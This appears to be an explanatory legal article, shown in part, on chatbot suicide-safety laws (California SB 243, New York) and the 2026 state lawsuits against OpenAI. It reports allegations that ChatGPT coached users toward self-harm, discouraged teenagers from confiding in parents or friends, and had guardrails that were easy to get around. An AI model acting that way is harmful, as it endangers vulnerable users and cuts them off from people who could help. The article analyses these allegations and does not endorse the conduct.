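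New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, deals more realistically with missed cases. It requires a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts, and for referring users to a crisis service when such thoughts are detected. A company has probably complied if it made a reasonable attempt and still missed someone, but it has broken the law if its software detected the danger and gave no referral. New York leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, whereas California lets injured people sue.

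### Publication and reports to the state

California's act requires operators to publish details of their protocols on their websites. This may be one of its most useful provisions, because testers can compare a published protocol with what the chatbot does. If the two differ, the company has also made a misleading statement about safety, as the eight states accuse OpenAI of doing.

From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. They must describe their protocols and say how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026.

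A count of referrals will be a very poor measure of how well a safeguard works. In the earlier example of a million messages, a classifier correctly flagged 495 and wrongly flagged 9,995. If every flag produced a referral, the company would report 10,490. A company whose classifier missed everyone at risk but raised the same false alarms would report 9,995 and look almost as good. A third company whose classifier caught the same 495 with a tenth of the false alarms would report about 1,500 and look by far the worst.

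The public needs to know what share of people at risk the chatbot missed. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thinking, so some may come close to estimating that share. But the act limits the report to the listed items, which don't include missed cases. A company could still publish its estimate elsewhere.

### Duties towards minors

The self-harm protocol protects users of every age. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI and take the measures against sexual content. For these users, the operator must also give a reminder, at least every three hours during a continuing interaction, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

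OpenAI says teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*), so a typical teenager would never see the three-hour reminder. Even Adam Raine, whose family alleges he used ChatGPT for 3.7 hours a day, might have seen one reminder a day, or none if he spread his use over several sittings.

Operators have a reason not to find out a user's age if their duty begins only when they know it. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT's replies acknowledged that a user was 13, but the account stayed on the adult version. In a case like that, a court would have to decide whether OpenAI "knew" the user's age. ZwillGen expects this question to become easier to answer because another California law requires app stores to pass age signals to developers.

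SB 243 will not help most of the families who are already suing. Adam Raine died before Newsom signed it, and courts generally presume that a new statute doesn't apply to earlier conduct. The 15-year-old who died in April 2026 lived in Lebanon. The act defines operators by their users in California, and it is unclear whether it protects someone abroad.

But complying with SB 243 doesn't protect an operator from claims under other laws, because the act leaves the operator's duties under all other laws in place. A company could fully meet the protocol requirement and still lose a negligence case or a case about its public statements.

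### The state complaints of October 2026

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. The states have the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints.

The states allege that ChatGPT has coached users to kill or hurt themselves, among other harms, and that OpenAI told the public it was safe. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) explains that the suits rely mainly on consumer protection laws, which forbid a company to sell a dangerous product and lie about it, rather than on product liability. The states want financial penalties and changes to ChatGPT.

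The states allege that some guardrails are easy to get around and that OpenAI rushed out new models without enough testing. Iowa accuses the company of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, particularly for minors, according to Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling parents or friends what they had told the chatbot, which would be the opposite of redirecting them to help.

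Two of the states' lawsuits also go beyond advertising. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that Arizona challenges ChatGPT's design as well as its marketing. Nebraska is suing under three state laws, which cover age-appropriate design, consumer protection and deceptive trade, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026).

The states have to identify statements that misled people. Bernard and Hendrix list OpenAI's original non-profit status, its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for the app. The age ratings are a stronger example than the non-profit status. A parent may well take a rating to mean that a 13-year-old can use the app safely, but very few parents will have chosen a chatbot because of its maker's corporate structure.

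Florida had sued in June, and its case shows the same difficulty. Its *Complaint* opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page on parental controls, which includes the phrase "Built with safety in mind", according to News From The States. The first numbered paragraph reads "Not so." That is effective writing but hard to prove, because OpenAI could have had safety in mind and still built something unsafe. American courts also often dismiss vague self-praise like OpenAI's phrase as puffery. A claim about how OpenAI tests its models is easier to check against the company's records.

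Florida can also rely on other claims. Its ten counts include negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

OpenAI responded to the October suits by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers, and said that "no system can be perfect". It also said that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that those under 18 need a parent's permission, and that the teenage version is designed to reduce exposure to self-harm content. The company wants industry-wide rules rather than rules for one company.

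Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that all of the allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous. Common Sense Media's tests give them some support, since none of the newly linked teenage accounts produced an alert. A later improvement wouldn't make an earlier statement true, but it could affect what a court orders OpenAI to change.

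A deception claim has a practical advantage for the states. In *Raine*, OpenAI relies partly on Adam's history before he used ChatGPT, and observers expect a similar defence here. That defence matters less when a state has to prove that a company misled consumers than when a family has to prove that a chatbot caused a death. New Mexico used this approach against Meta, and a jury imposed $375 million in penalties over Meta's claims that its platforms were safe for children. A judge later ordered a further $567 million in relief.

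### The argument that some failures are unavoidable

OpenAI is right that no system can be perfect, since people at risk and people not at risk can send the same message. A court that held OpenAI liable for every missed case would in effect be penalizing it for offering a chatbot at all.

But a lawsuit is usually about one failure, and the argument that some failures are unavoidable doesn't show that this one was. A carmaker whose brakes didn't work can't defend itself by pointing out that some road deaths are unavoidable. OpenAI would have to show that the particular failure was unavoidable, for example because nothing in the conversation distinguished this user from people who were not at risk. That would be hard to argue about an account that OpenAI's own classifier had flagged hundreds of times.

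American product law already has a category for products that nobody can make completely safe. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the case law, gives the example of the early rabies vaccine, which could cause serious injury but protected people from a fatal disease. The maker of such a product is not strictly liable for its unavoidable dangers if it prepared the product properly and gave adequate warning.

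California courts have applied this exception mainly to prescription drugs and implanted medical devices, so OpenAI may not be able to use it. The condition is still instructive, because a maker that calls a danger unavoidable admits knowing about it and is then expected to tell people.

OpenAI disclosed some limits of its safeguards in its August 2025 admission about long conversations and in the test results in its system cards. These disclosures make it harder to argue that the company claimed its safeguards were perfect. After that admission, however, OpenAI can't say it didn't know about the problem with long conversations. A parent who has seen only the app and its age rating is also unlikely to have read a system card.

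The companies also argue that users broke the terms of use. In product cases, makers generally have to allow for misuse they could foresee, and OpenAI has trained its models since 2023 to respond to users who ask about self-harm. The safeguard is also meant for people who hide their reason for asking. SB 243 makes no exception for users who break the terms, since its duty to refer depends on what the user expresses.

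The terms are an even weaker defense against a claim of deception. A state is not a party to them, and a rule against misuse doesn't correct a misleading statement about safety. The terms would help OpenAI more if it had clearly shown parents the relevant limits when they gave permission.

### The argument that foreseeable failures create a duty

The plaintiffs argue that if OpenAI knows its safeguards will sometimes fail, it should warn people, restrict who can use ChatGPT or design it differently.

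This argument also needs a limit. Every chatbot and every crisis line will foreseeably fail some of the time, so a duty to prevent all foreseeable failures would force both to close. Sam Altman told Politico in October that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, answered that "we refuse to accept that". Neither said what failure rate would be acceptable. Altman's remark could justify almost any rate, and Bird's reply, if she meant it literally, would rule out any chatbot that talks to the public.

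This objection applies least to the duty to warn, because a company can describe a limit that it can't remove. SB 243 requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", which is true but gives parents nothing to act on. It would be more useful to tell parents that the protections can weaken in a long conversation, that alerts can miss an emergency, and that they should ask their child directly if they are worried. OpenAI's help pages already include some of this. Such a warning would help a teenager in crisis much less, because they probably wouldn't read it or wouldn't care.

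Restricting access to a chatbot prevents failures that a warning can't, but it also takes away the chatbot's benefits. It makes most sense where the risk is high and little would be lost, and how much teenagers would lose is disputed. OpenAI says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. That figure doesn't settle the dispute, because a teenager who uses ChatGPT for schoolwork may also turn to it when in despair.

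The argument that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT differently depends on whether a better design was available. Under California's strict liability rules, once a plaintiff shows that a design caused the harm, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. OpenAI could probably prove this for its decision to let ChatGPT keep talking to people in distress. Its failure to respond to an account with hundreds of flags would be much harder to defend, since a small review team could have looked at the worst cases.

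However, plaintiffs don't always ask for the better design. Several families want ChatGPT to end any conversation about self-harm and to alert an emergency contact immediately, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Ending these conversations has the drawbacks of refusing the whole subject, and immediate alerts would leave no time for a reviewer to remove false alarms. Ordering either could reduce missed cases but harm other users.

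The safeguards OpenAI has added since the Raines sued could become evidence that a better design was possible. California bars plaintiffs from using later improvements to prove negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. But the state's Supreme Court held in 1974 that the bar doesn't apply to strict liability. If the court in San Francisco decides that ChatGPT is a product, the families may be able to show a jury these safeguards.
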